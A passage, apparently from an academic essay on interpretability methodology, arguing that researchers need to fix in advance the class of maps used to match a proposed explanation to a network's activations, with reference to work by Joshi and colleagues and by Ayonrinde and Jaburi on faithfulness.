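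Fixing the rules in advance matters most when a researcher can try many maps. If the first class of maps gives no match, the researcher can try a larger class, and the theorem about unrestricted maps implies that this will usually produce a match eventually. Such a match is little evidence about the network, whatever the researcher's purpose.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Joshi and colleagues also vary the standard with the task. They suggest that steering may require only the right group of coordinates, while editing a model's knowledge requires each individual coordinate. A researcher can therefore choose a rule to suit the purpose, as long as they choose it before seeing which rule produces a match.

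Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require more of an explanation than usefulness. They argue that each network contains a single underlying explanation of its own behaviour, and they call a proposed explanation faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer. This is stricter than comparing outputs. But B1 is a single 0 or 1, while a layer may hold thousands of numbers, so measuring how closely they match requires first choosing a map between them.
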